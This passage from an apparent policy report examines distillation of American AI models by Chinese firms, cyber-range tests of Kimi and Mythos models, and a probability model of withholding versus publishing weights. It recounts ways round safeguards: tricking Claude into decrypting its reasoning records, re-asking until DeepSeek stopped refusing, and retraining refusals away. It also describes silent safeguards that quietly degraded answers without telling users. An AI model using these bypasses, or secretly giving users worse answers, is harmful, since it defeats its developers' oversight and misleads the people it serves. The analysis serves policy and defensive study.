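| A hosted model | Accounts and requests | Yes | A false account, a stolen key or a rival's model |
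| Model weights | Very little, since copying is almost free | No | Theft, or downloading an open-weight model |

The two kinds of control also affect different adversaries. A chip shortage slows a state or large company that wants to train its own models, and the effect can last for years because chip factories are hard to build. It does not stop a fraudster who rents access to a finished model. Cutting off access to a hosted model stops the fraudster at least for a while, but a foreign intelligence service is harder to exclude.

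Nationality is a particularly poor test for access to a model. The June order excluded Anthropic's own foreign engineers and Legion's employees in Canada, but in principle it would have left an American criminal free to use Fable. In practice it cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A chip exporter has weeks to investigate a buyer before a shipment leaves. If officials want a model company to make similar distinctions between customers, it needs to have checked them before the government issues an order.

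## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies

American export rules limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. Those companies can partly compensate for these limits through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American models. In 2026, American developers, and then the US government, accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

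### How distillation works

A developer writes questions in the area where it wants its own model to improve. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", collects the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the "student", to give the remaining answers to the same questions.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small academic example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers could reuse each answer as often as they liked after OpenAI's one opportunity to charge for it.

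A finished answer doesn't show how the teacher model reached it, so distillers also want the teacher's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades as training rewards, so the student model learns from its own attempts as well as from the teacher's answers.

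Distillation probably works best for skills that are fully visible in the teacher's output, such as writing code or choosing which software tool to use next. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies concentrated on these skills. Broad knowledge should transfer less well, because even millions of answers cover only part of what a large model has learned. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. Distillation also cannot directly copy answers the teacher refuses to give.

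A student model may not inherit its teacher's safeguards. Some are separate filters on the servers of the teacher's developer, which the student's developer never receives. The student learns the teacher's own refusals only if they are in its training data, and a developer who wants useful answers has good reason to remove them. The student's developer can add its own safeguards but may choose not to. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped them develop exploits and carry out simulated attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

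### The accusations and the evidence

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to extract results from American models, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Anthropic published figures later that month and has since added to them.

| Anthropic's disclosure (2026) | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
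| February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | More than 23 million |

The three companies in the February disclosure together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's operators used almost 25,000 between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The September figure comes from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

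Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The case is plausible, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

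On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a detailed account. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in part through "transfer stations", unofficial services that resell access to American models and hide where requests come from. They also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, though SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the government directed them.

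The advisory names the models each company targeted, but the timing limits what some of its claims can explain. For example, it says distillation helped train DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so its answers could only have improved later versions. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but the figure dates from December 2024, so only distillation before then is relevant to it.

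CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for its recent Kimi models. Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a prepared company could collect many answers in that time. Fable's answers may have improved the last stage of training, but they are unlikely to account for most of what Kimi K3 can do.

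### The Chinese reply

Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers widely use it, often to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems, so the American complaint rests largely on broken terms of service and false accounts. US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne's sources, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

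China's commerce ministry was less conciliatory in public. In a statement that month, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said the accusations lacked evidence and had no legal basis. It cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign that Chinese companies do their own research, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry rejected the accusation while arguing that the practice was common in both countries.

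The charge of a double standard has some merit. CyberScoop notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of illegally training models on their work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But the developers of those models have published them, so building on them doesn't require thousands of false accounts.

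### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Anthropic takes a middle position, saying that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

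Kimi K3's test results have become part of this argument. The British and American institutes published them in July 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes switched off the separate safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for developing exploits | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
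| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

These scores look surprisingly low given the world-class results Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3 on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit development, and a model trained on them would learn only the programming.

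The scores are consistent with this explanation but are only weak evidence for it. Moonshot may have put more effort into the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Kimi K3 may also just be several months behind. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that the British institute measured for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview. If The Decoder is right, filters against hacking also keep hacking skill out of copies. The protection is only partial, since Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. General coding ability may bring some hacking ability with it.

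Better evidence came in November, after American developers had made distillation harder. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the new safeguards had slowed its work, according to Constantin. Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a source who attributes the delay partly to the safeguards. This suggests that distillation was more than a minor convenience. But these are anonymous accounts from a few people, and neither company stopped work. Z.AI released a smaller model that month and said that a new design let the model match others about three times its size.

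### Competition or diversion

Much of what the advisory describes is a commercial dispute. For example, it accuses Alibaba of using answers from Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' customer service. American developers lose sales if a cheaper rival answers customers' questions equally well, but that makes nobody less safe. The developers have an interest in presenting the loss as a threat to national security, particularly when they ask the government for help.

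Distillation becomes a security problem when the copied skill is dangerous and the student model's developer passes it on with weaker controls. Suppose an American company lets only vetted defenders use a model's exploit-writing ability, and one defender's account supplies enough answers to train a student model. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, criminals get a version of an ability the American company would have refused to sell them. This is diversion even if the developer only wanted a better coding product.

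Who uses a distilled model also matters. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examined Chinese research and found distilled models already in use or proposed for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Because the finding combines existing systems with proposals, it doesn't show how many are in service. These uses help explain why a government might care about a skill as ordinary as sorting documents quickly, which is useful to intelligence services as well as law firms.

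### Countermeasures and honest customers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company needs someone else's account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers most often exploited. But one reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Lawfare describes intermediaries who forge identity documents or, if that fails, travel to poor countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. Students, professors and hobbyists in China also pay for these services, so the business would survive without AI companies as customers. Stricter checks raise the resellers' costs but also delay honest applicants.

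Per-account limits do little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges average about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Developers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or tens of thousands of near-identical requests. The MiniMax case suggests this can work, but large businesses that run the same task on every customer record and researchers who are testing the model also send near-identical requests.

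The September advisory recommends that developers quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, for example with shallower reasoning. A distiller who knew about the change would switch accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would get bad answers without knowing it. The method may also fail against its targets. CyberInsider reports that the advisory describes quality checks the Chinese companies use to detect altered answers. An ordinary business is less likely to have such checks, so it could act on a bad answer.

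Anthropic had already run into this problem in June. Users were notified when Fable 5 passed a suspected distillation request to a weaker model. Anthropic had also added safeguards against some work on developing language models, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that these were invisible. Anthropic made them visible after users protested. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could release them quickly with few false alarms, and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

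A developer can also reveal less of the model's reasoning. Anthropic sends customers' software an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, which the software returns with the next request so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found that by editing the earlier conversation, they could get Claude to decrypt and print the record. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its servers now check whether the conversation before the record has changed. If it has, they return an error or, if the customer prefers, delete the record. On several recent models, a record works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller cannot move its collected records to a new account after a ban.

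This measure targets the most valuable material and doesn't require Anthropic to guess which users are honest, but distillers can still train on the final answers. Programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through may also need rewriting, and deleting the records can make a task considerably more expensive. Anthropic applied the rule only to new accounts on its older models, where it saw the most abuse, but to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

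Legal action has done little so far. As of June, American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026). A developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who was behind the false accounts and then enforce the judgment in China. The US government could put the companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that it had not done so over distillation by mid-October. Harsher penalties could also hurt American businesses. China's commerce ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

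None of these measures works well if only some developers adopt them. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began to distil Google's and Meta's latest models instead. The safeguards delayed Moonshot somewhat, but a distiller needs only one good model to copy. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies, and the advisory calls for more sharing of this kind. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

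### Theft of weights

A company that stole a model's weights would get the whole model, including abilities that the developer's filters keep from customers. The company would need enough chips to run the model but would not have to buy millions of its answers.

There is little public evidence on how well companies protect their models' weights. The 2026 accusations are about collecting models' answers, not stealing weights. The distillation campaigns are mild evidence that the companies involved did not have Claude's weights, since a company that had them would have had little reason to run thousands of false accounts. The campaigns are not evidence of whether an intelligence service has secretly stolen a model. Anthropic delayed a recent model's early training to improve security, which suggests that it did not consider its existing protection good enough for that model.

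## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of withholding

An adversary does not need to copy or steal a restricted model if another company publishes one that is just as good. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and supplies it only to vetted organisations. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In December the British government's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, or simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

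### The December test

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that both models worked through the same software, with tools from Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, and no internet connection. The institute switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplies it to customers.

The first range, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker ways of logging in are disabled. The model starts inside the network and must complete a 23-step attack. In the harder version, Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no passwords and can reach only a website with a deliberate weakness. The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and a security review had found no way in.

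| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, full attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached | 20 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced, full attacks | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, full attacks | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the institute gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as the successful ones, one full attack would cost about $140 on the first range and $420 on the second, still very little for control of a company's network.

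The scores of 3 and 2 are close, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the models are equally good. If one model succeeded 40% of the time and the other 20%, the weaker one would match or beat the stronger in about 22% of such comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The average step reached is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts, and on that measure the models were one step apart. The failures on Zero Energy also leave some doubt, since a model that could complete it 10% of the time would have a 28% chance of failing twelve times in a row.

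A single success still shows that an attack is possible, and an adversary who can retry for a few dozen dollars doesn't need a high success rate.

A range is easier to attack than a well-defended network. Nobody was watching these ranges, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the models. In a bank, an alarm at the fifth step might lead someone to disconnect the machine before the sixth. The builders had put a route into both versions of Doing Life, and none of the networks used cloud services. The test also left out some skills, including writing new exploits. Still, plenty of small companies have nobody watching their networks at night, and a real intruder could help the model when it got stuck. So the results are a better guide to the danger for a dental practice than for a bank.

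The best hosted models are well ahead of both. A week earlier, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, took over the hardest range in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, though an error in the set-up had given it a head start.

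### How the gap is measured

The AI Security Institute measures how many months open-weight models trail behind closed ones. It gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tests, finds the earlier closed model with the most similar results, and counts the time between the two release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges. The tasks run from problems for a technically minded novice to ones that usually need ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The main range simulated the 32-step corporate attack that the institute had used to test Mythos Preview.

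| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 32-step range | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Three new ranges | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4½ months |

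The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it narrowed before July 2026 and has roughly held since. The evidence for the narrowing is thin, because the 2025 figure comes from internal tests and the institute has not published the results for individual models, while the 2026 figure comes from a handful of models. The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not try to maximize their performance.

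A lag of the same number of months can represent very different gains in ability. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in the spring of 2026, and the July report warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Kimi K3.1 Pro then repeated them after the usual lag. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If it is right, anyone will then be able to download a model that can take over something like Zero Energy.

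The gap also applies to only one kind of substitute, and a rival's hosted model can arrive much sooner. Less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

### Why companies publish weights, and who benefits

Moonshot still sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it also gives away the model, which must have cost a great deal to train. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot could keep earning money from subscriptions and from businesses that connect their software to its servers, even after other companies began to host its models.

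The size of the models helps protect Moonshot's revenue. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, the model from which it made K3.1 Pro. Few customers own that much equipment, so most will rent the model from somebody. Moonshot also gives itself a short lead by selling access before it publishes the weights. It did this for eleven days with Kimi K3, and when it launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the earlier model came with a restrictive licence, which can also protect revenue.

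Larger companies have other reasons for openness. Meta, which published the Llama models, argued that businesses want to adapt a model, keep their data at home and avoid dependence on one supplier. It estimated that its largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that it gains when many developers build on its models. Governments may have their own reasons. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for international open-source communities and help for poorer countries, which would also spread Chinese technology.

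Besides getting a low price, a company that has downloaded a model can rely on it for years because the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of the AI Security Institute's own work, requires access to the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models also help people who check old software that rarely gets a security review. That benefit is plausible but unmeasured, and it depends on the checks leading to repairs.

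Publishing a model's weights provides only limited transparency. It doesn't reveal what data the developer used, and Scientific American quotes a warning that users cannot fully examine where such a model came from or what it might do with their data.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey has built a mathematical model of this choice. In it, a company that already has a dual-use AI model chooses one of four policies. It can keep the AI model on its own servers, give selected defenders a period of exclusive access before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none. Commey compares these policies by their effects on sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders.

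If the company withholds its model, the other groups look for substitutes. Each group finds one at a random time, with a constant rate λ (lambda) per year. A constant rate means that someone who has searched for ten months without success is no closer than someone who started this morning. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of having a substitute by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

For illustration, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Sophisticated adversaries get access sooner because they can steal weights, copy a hosted model through distillation or buy access under a false name, while a small software project or a hospital usually can't. For opportunistic adversaries, λ is close to zero. Publication gives everyone access immediately, so each group gains the access it would otherwise have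 lacked.

| Group | Has a substitute after a year of withholding | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Almost none | Almost 100 percentage points |

On these numbers, withholding delays defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop. This assumes that the AI model is equally useful to both groups. If it were more than about 1.28 times as useful to the adversaries (e^0.25, from the difference between the two rates), publication would benefit them more than defenders after a year.

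Publication can be a mistake even when defenders gain more access than sophisticated adversaries do, because access has different consequences for different groups. Suppose, with invented values, that universal access would let defenders prevent 100 units of harm, let sophisticated adversaries cause 60, and let opportunistic ones cause 30. Publication then adds about 50 units of protection (0.50 × 100) and 53 of harm (0.39 × 60 + 30), so the company should withhold the model. If the opportunists could cause only 20 units of harm, the total harm would fall to 43 and publication would be better. The harm total should also include an estimate of lasting damage from weights that nobody can recall. Anyone who argues that spies will get the technology anyway therefore still has to estimate what fraudsters will do with it.

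Once a substitute is public, withholding a model takes tools away from defenders without weakening sophisticated adversaries, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage. Mythos 5 is now close to this case for the abilities that the British ranges measure, and opportunists can rent Kimi K3.1 Pro as a substitute. Anthropic therefore has less reason than it had in June to make a small security firm wait for Mythos 5. The case for restricting Astra's hacking abilities is stronger, because neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do what Astra did on Zero Energy.

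### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first release, such as Project Glasswing, is meant to protect people before adversaries catch up. In Commey's model, it succeeds for a given defender who finishes their protective work before either the adversary finds a substitute or the company publishes the weights. The defender finishes at a constant rate μ per year, the adversary finds a substitute at rate λ, and the period of exclusive access lasts τ years.

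The probability that the defender finishes in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The probability that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives

∫ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the period never ended. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the period ends.

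Suppose protection takes three months on average (μ = 4), the adversary takes six months on average to catch up (λ = 2), and the defender has six months of exclusive access (τ = 0.5). The first factor is 4/6, or 67%. The second is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The head start therefore works about 63% of the time.

| Average time to protect | Average time for the adversary to catch up | Exclusive access | Chance of success |
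|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 67% |
| 6 weeks | 6 months | 6 months | 79% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 26% |

Doubling the period of exclusive access adds less than four percentage points to the chance of success, while halving the time it takes to protect a system adds sixteen. A company that wants to make good use of its head start should therefore focus on helping people install repairs. When defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, even unlimited exclusive access helps little. In one of Commey's examples, where protecting a system takes two years and adversaries catch up in three months, the chance of success cannot exceed one in nine.

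The formula covers one piece of protective work, but many organisations need several. If a hospital depends on two suppliers that work independently, each with the rates in the first row, the chance that both finish in time is about 47%.

### Testing the assumptions

The constant rate is the easiest assumption to doubt. It means an adversary is as likely to catch up in the first week as in the sixth month, whereas open-weight models have recently taken at least four months to catch up. If the adversary could catch up only by using an open-weight model that appeared after exactly six months, the head start in the first row would succeed 86% of the time instead of 63%. The formula is too pessimistic in that case, but it is more accurate for a state agency that can also steal weights or switch to a rival's hosted model, because those opportunities could come at any time.

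In the model, each group also searches for a substitute separately, but the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave adversaries and defenders the same substitute on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the calculation leaves out such shared events. The more often both groups get a substitute at the same time, the less their waiting times differ, and the weaker the claim that withholding favours sophisticated adversaries.

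Attackers can still put the model to use faster than defenders. A criminal gang can use a new model against a target the same evening, whereas a hospital must first make sure that an automated tool won't shut down a ward. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The article also notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is some evidence that the defenders' early access helped, though attack counts may miss successful espionage because spies try to avoid detection.

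Glasswing's partners had a Mythos-class model for about seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By then, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so the figure doesn't give an average repair time, but three months looks optimistic for volunteers. Large companies that fix their own products do better, so one value of μ cannot describe both groups.

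In the model, a substitute is also either adequate or not. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be adequate for an attack on a small company but useless against a network like Zero Energy, so each task would need its own λ. The measured gap of four to seven months does not provide these values, because it compares release dates, whereas λ depends on when a particular group can actually use an AI model, which nobody has measured.

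Commey tested the four policies on 2,048 combinations of invented inputs. Publication with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Continued control was best in 7.7% of combinations when the allowed range of inputs was narrower and in 32.3% when it was wider. It did better when opportunistic misuse was severe and worse when adversaries caught up quickly. The assumed benefits of openness affected the results at least as much as how quickly adversaries caught up, which suggests that people who disagree about open release may be disagreeing about its benefits.

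### Positions on open release

Few of the companies and governments involved want to publish every model or none. Anthropic wants safeguards to become stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI asked the US Senate in 2023 for licensing or registration of the most capable models, and published open-weight models in 2025. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models but calls for tighter controls on chips. Those controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. China requires security assessments for some domestic public AI services, but it cannot recall copies of a model held abroad.

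Tiered openness is a middle course in which a developer shares more dangerous abilities less openly. OpenAI does this by model, keeping its strongest models on its servers while publishing the weights of others. It published two open-weight models in 2025, the smaller of which can run in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have. Before publishing them, OpenAI retrained them to behave badly and tested the result, a sensible precaution because adversaries can retrain them too.

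According to Maier, Moonshot's limit is instead that open weights should not advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and the company says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The British test gives this some support, since Kimi matched a model more than four months old. But the public never had free use of that model's hacking abilities, because Fable 5 blocked them. Moonshot thus compared its model with what others had built, while an opportunistic adversary cares about what others will let it use. The limit also rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model, so it can delay the open release of an ability but never rule it out as too dangerous.

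Commey proposes that a company end a defender-first period when specified work is finished, such as tested patches and help for organisations that could not otherwise install them, and that it reconsider its decision when a comparable foreign model appears. This is better than a fixed date if somebody outside the company checks the work. Without that check, a company that prefers not to publish could always add another milestone.

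A developer could choose a middle option between hosting a model and releasing its weights publicly, which is to give private copies to vetted users such as a hospital group or emergency team. They could use these copies in incidents where hosted models refuse to help, as happened after the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the weights would then be on more computers, and a single theft would be enough to make them public.

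### Which safeguards survive a download

Downloading a model ends the developer's monitoring and bans, but other safeguards last longer.

| Safeguard | What happens after a download | Whom it still delays |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, filters and bans | They don't apply to private copies | Only people who use a hosted version |
| Trained refusals | Users can retrain the model to stop refusing | People who don't look for a modified copy |
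| Removal of data before training | The gap stays until somebody fills it | People without the missing data or the skill to use it |
| A restrictive licence | Only people who respect it obey | Businesses that a court can reach |
| The model's size | The user needs many chips or a hosting company | People without money, until smaller copies appear |

In July the AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals were easy to bypass. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but testers got past the refusals by asking again. In Commey's model, even removable refusals are worth including when the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct.

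Moonshot relied on leaving out data instead. Maier recounts that the model's ability to write exploits had grown steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the model's trial-and-error training. It removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Each version received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the public one on 81.0%.

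Developers rarely publish comparisons like this one, and the result is discouraging. Removing the security data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still usually succeeded. Because most of its hacking ability remained without that data, the result is also good evidence that such ability comes with general programming skill. No one outside Moonshot has repeated the comparison.

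Once people can download a model, the safeguards they cannot remove are the victim's own defences. A patched server stays patched whichever model attacks it, and a network where staff respond to alarms is harder to enter than any of the three British ranges. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to put basic protections in place now, before stronger models become available to everyone.

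## Nuclear technology, encryption and security-testing software compared

Before anyone could download an AI model, governments and companies tried to keep other dual-use technologies from adversaries. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so only the intended reader can understand them, costs almost nothing to copy. Criminals pirated Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing computer security. AI resembles each in some respects.

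### Nuclear exports and the Khan network

The United States kept nuclear technology secret until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. It then declassified much of what it knew, and exports began. In one of the first large transfers, Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, explains that the reactor came without international inspections, partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would have carried them out. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, and India extracted enough from CIRUS fuel to explode a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. India called the explosion a peaceful test.

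India's 1974 nuclear test showed that buyers could misuse technology supplied for peaceful use, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG*. Exporting countries formed the group in response. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* reports that American officials also saw a growing danger as suppliers competed to sell reactors.

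By the end of 1975 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed on a list of nuclear equipment and on conditions for selling it. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to accept inspections of what it bought. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, since a country could otherwise accept inspections of an imported reactor and build a bomb at another site, but France refused. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and did not resume until 1991. It had also failed to agree on controls for dual-use goods, such as electronic parts with ordinary industrial uses. Stewart found that Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying such goods, but with no forum for suppliers, coordinating controls on particular items took several years.

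Pakistan needed those parts for gas centrifuges, whose design came from Urenco, a commercial enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up by treaty. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to raise that share to about 3 to 5% for most power stations, or about 90% for a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that Urenco's centrifuges can serve either purpose.

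A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in May 1972. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited the enrichment plant within a week, without official clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year he spent 16 days, unsupervised, translating the designs of advanced German centrifuges. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

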